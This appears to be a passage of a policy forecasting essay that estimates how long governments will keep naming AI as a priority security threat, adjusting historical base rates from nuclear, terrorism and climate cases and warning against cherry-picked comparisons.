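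Incidents can also become routine. In 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan for international control of atomic energy, warned that time "habituates us to existing conditions". Cyberattacks may be the best guide, because they kept happening. Officials kept naming them, but they still lost first place in the American assessment. Repeated incidents seem to do more to keep a threat on the list than to preserve its rank. For AI, a reasonable adjustment is to cut the rate at which threats stop being named by about 30%, and by no more than half.

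### Old threats that AI makes worse

Suppose the American assessment of 2031 has no section on AI but opens with bioweapons that amateurs can make with AI's help. A researcher who searched only the headings would record AI as removed, even though AI was the reason bioweapons had moved to the front.

In 2021, the American assessment moved much of its material on cyberattacks into its chapters on countries. AI could be split up in the same way. Leah Siskind, an AI researcher at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told The Cipher Brief that AI is "a whole portfolio" of threats rather than a single one. She listed adversaries using AI for propaganda and hacking, stealing American models, and racing to build military systems. Each of these threats could fit under an existing heading, such as cyberattacks, espionage or China.

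Bioterrorism shows how hard it can be to tell a successor from an old threat. McCallum said many terrorists had wanted chemical, biological or radiological weapons since the September 11 attacks, but had found them difficult to get. AI might remove that difficulty. If a terrorist group then used AI to make a pathogen, officials could reasonably classify the threat as terrorism, weapons proliferation or AI.

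AI could also stop being listed as a threat because it has become so widely used. Officials rarely mention that a cyberattack involves a computer. If every spy, soldier and criminal uses AI in 2036, officials may see just as little reason to mention it, even if it does more harm than ever.

It is best to decide in advance what counts as naming AI. AI should count as still named if the document identifies it as a cause of danger anywhere in the text. Under that rule, if officials fold AI into other threats, the spell ends only when they stop mentioning its role. Folding AI into other threats still shortens the expected spell somewhat, so the exit rate should go up by perhaps 20%. It should go up much more under a rule that requires a separate AI heading.

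### Wealth and military advantage

Many officials want more AI, which was never true of terrorism or epidemics, so they and the companies that sell it have reason to oppose treating it as a threat. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted an AI strategy that ranked the risks of moving too slowly above those of moving imperfectly. The Pentagon also designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to waive limits on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, according to The Cipher Brief.

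The promotion of peaceful nuclear technology, which Boyer describes, is a milder precedent. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1960s, promised cheap power, medical wonders and plentiful food. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson gave a speech called "Nuclear Power: Key to a Golden Age of Mankind". Boyer thinks these hopes partly neutralized the fear of nuclear weapons, although nuclear power did not make the weapons any safer. AI's benefits could neutralize fear more effectively, because people can already use the technology themselves.

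Earlier dangers have also come from things people want, such as the smog from cars in Downs's example. Fossil fuels are an even clearer case. The American government stopped naming climate change as a threat, but only after at least twelve years and two changes of the party in power. Threats with profitable causes seem more likely to lose their designation, but not to lose it quickly.

The same interests can also keep AI on the list. A government that wants the best AI has a strong reason to call a rival's AI a threat. Two bills before Congress in 2026 would let lawmakers review sales of advanced chips to adversaries and would set up a legal response to the copying of American models. If they pass, those powers will rest on statute, and in Lewis's study, agencies created by statute were more durable. Even MI5, which takes loss of control seriously, wants Britain to keep a "capability edge"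 over its enemies, according to Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026).

Commercial and military interests should therefore keep foreign AI on the list for longer, but shorten the time that AI escaping its developers' control stays there. If either danger counts, the two effects may roughly cancel out. For loss of control alone, the exit rate could easily be three times as high. The first American designation of loss of control as a threat, in Biden's order, lasted less than fifteen months.

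### Fast progress and calendar years

The base rate is measured in calendar years, but AI may change more in one year than an ordinary threat does in several. McCallum said MI5 units that study what Britain's adversaries might do over the next five years now see those time frames shrinking because of AI, according to El Balad's *الاستخبارات البريطانية ستؤدي دورًا رئيسيًا في مواجهة تهديدات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

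If everything that affects AI's status happened twice as fast, five years would be equivalent to ten at the normal pace. The chance that officials would still name AI after five years would fall from 80% to 64%. At three times the normal pace, it would be about 51%.

Much of what affects AI's status as a priority threat can't speed up the way the technology can. The American assessment comes out once a year, British strategies come out every few years, and presidents serve four-year terms. Militaries also take years to turn AI into an advantage on the battlefield, according to The Cipher Brief, even though it cites estimates that Chinese open models trail the best American systems by three to six months. The public doesn't seem to be changing its priorities faster either, since the British and German polls showed no lasting rise in the rate of change.

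Fast progress is more likely to change which AI danger officials talk about. AI-made election propaganda was prominent in American testimony in 2024 and almost absent two years later. Forecasters should therefore expect any one kind of misuse to stay on the agenda only briefly. For AI in general, the base rate needs only a small correction. Raising the exit rate by 20% seems about right, and doubling it is a reasonable upper limit.

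### Endings by catastrophe or solution

Engineers might solve the problem of controlling advanced AI, or AI might cause a catastrophe that leaves no government to publish a threat list. Either event would end AI's time as a priority, so both possibilities should shorten its expected length.

Other priority threats have also ended. The Soviet Union collapsed, and the World Health Organization ended most of its emergencies after epidemics subsided. The only threat to rank first in the American assessment and then vanish from it was an economic crisis that passed. The base rate therefore already includes endings of this kind, and adding a large amount to it for a possible solution to the AI threat would count them twice.

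Solving the control problem also wouldn't remove the other dangers, so officials would still have reasons to name AI as a priority threat. An AI system that always did what its user wanted would be more useful to a terrorist or a hostile army, unless it also refused harmful requests. A partial solution could easily reassure the public, as the test ban did, but the nuclear record suggests that security officials would keep working on the threat.

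The record contains no catastrophes that destroyed a government, because only surviving countries have archives to study. Their absence is not evidence that the risk is low, so forecasters have to add their own estimate. A 10% chance of such a catastrophe within ten years is about one percentage point a year, and a 30% chance is about 3.5 points a year.

Unlike human extinction, an AI disaster that killed thousands would probably keep AI high on the policy agenda, much as the September 11 attacks put terrorism first in American strategy for about sixteen years. A forecast should therefore list the possible endings separately. AI could be off the agenda in 2036 because the problem was solved, because people lost interest, or because no one survived.

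### Adjusting the rate

A forecaster can start with the 4.4% annual exit rate for threats named in the American assessment and multiply it by a factor for each of these differences. A factor of 0.7 makes an exit 30% less likely each year, and a factor of 1.2 makes it 20% more likely. Catastrophe and solution are separate ways for a threat's time on the agenda to end, so the forecaster adds their rates to this one.

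| Difference | Effect on AI's time as a priority | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| New incidents | Longer | × 0.7 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Absorption into other threats | Shorter | × 1.2 | 1 to 1.5 |
| Wealth and military advantage | Either | × 1 | 0.7 to 1.5 |
| Fast progress | Shorter | × 1.2 | 1 to 2 |
| Catastrophe or full solution | Shorter | + 1 point | 0 to 2 points |

These factors are judgments, and readers who disagree can substitute their own. The best guesses give 4.4% × 0.7 × 1.2 × 1 × 1.2, which is still about 4.4%. Adding one percentage point raises this to 5.4%.

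| | Annual exit rate | Still named after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 4.4% | 80% | 64% |
| Best guess | 5.4% | 76% | 57% |
| Likely range | 3.5–10.6% | 57–83% | 32–70% |
| Every adjustment at its longest | 1.5% | 93% | 86% |
| Every adjustment at its shortest | 22% | 29% | 9% |

The likely range assumes that errors in the four factors are independent, so they partly cancel, and that the added point stays fixed. The last two rows show the results if every judgment is wrong in the same direction.

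The best guess is close to the unadjusted forecast because some of AI's peculiarities favor a longer spell on policy agendas and others favor a shorter one. Even if AI is unlike any earlier threat, that alone is not a good reason to expect a much longer or shorter spell.

Changing what the forecast is about matters more than most of the adjustments.

| What the forecast is about | Chance after 5 years | Chance after 10 years |
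|---|---|---|
| Officials still name AI in any sense | 76% | 57% |
| Officials still name loss of control | 46% | 21% |
| AI still ranks first, if it gets there | 18% | 3% |

The second row uses a factor of three for commercial and military interests. The third row applies the first row's best guesses to the 28% exit rate for first place, and its likely range after five years is 1% to 39%.

The starting rate is also uncertain. Its 95% interval of 0.1% to 12% is wider than the likely range from all the adjustments. More data on ordinary threats would probably improve the forecast at least as much as another argument about what makes AI special.

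### Choosing the comparison to suit the conclusion

Anyone who already knows what they want to conclude about AI can find a past threat that supports it.

| Past case | What happened | Conclusion it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fear in the polls | Fell from 64% to 16% in six years | AI is a scare that will pass |
| The Soviet Union in defense planning | Ranked first for about 45 years | AI needs permanent institutions |
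| Climate change in the assessment | Disappeared in one edition after at least twelve years | The next president will settle the matter |

All three histories are accurate. Choosing nuclear weapons as the comparison doesn't remove the problem, because nuclear history includes many different episodes. Hatz found that some studies use the years before the first bomb, others use arms control, and others use the regulation of power plants. Earlier work tended to use the 1940s, while more recent work often uses later treaties and regulators.

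The best safeguard is to choose the document and the status before looking for comparisons. It also helps to write down each factor and the reason for it before multiplying them. If all the factors point the same way, the forecaster should look harder for one that doesn't. The forecaster can also check whether the argument for setting the record aside would have worked equally well for an older threat.

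That last check is hard for the third view to pass. In November 1957 the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, a new group that campaigned against nuclear testing, bought a large advertisement in *The New York Times*. Boyer quotes it as saying, "We are facing a danger unlike any danger that has ever existed." That was a reasonable description of the hydrogen bomb. Twelve years later, although nuclear arsenals were far more destructive, the group dropped the word "Nuclear" from its name.
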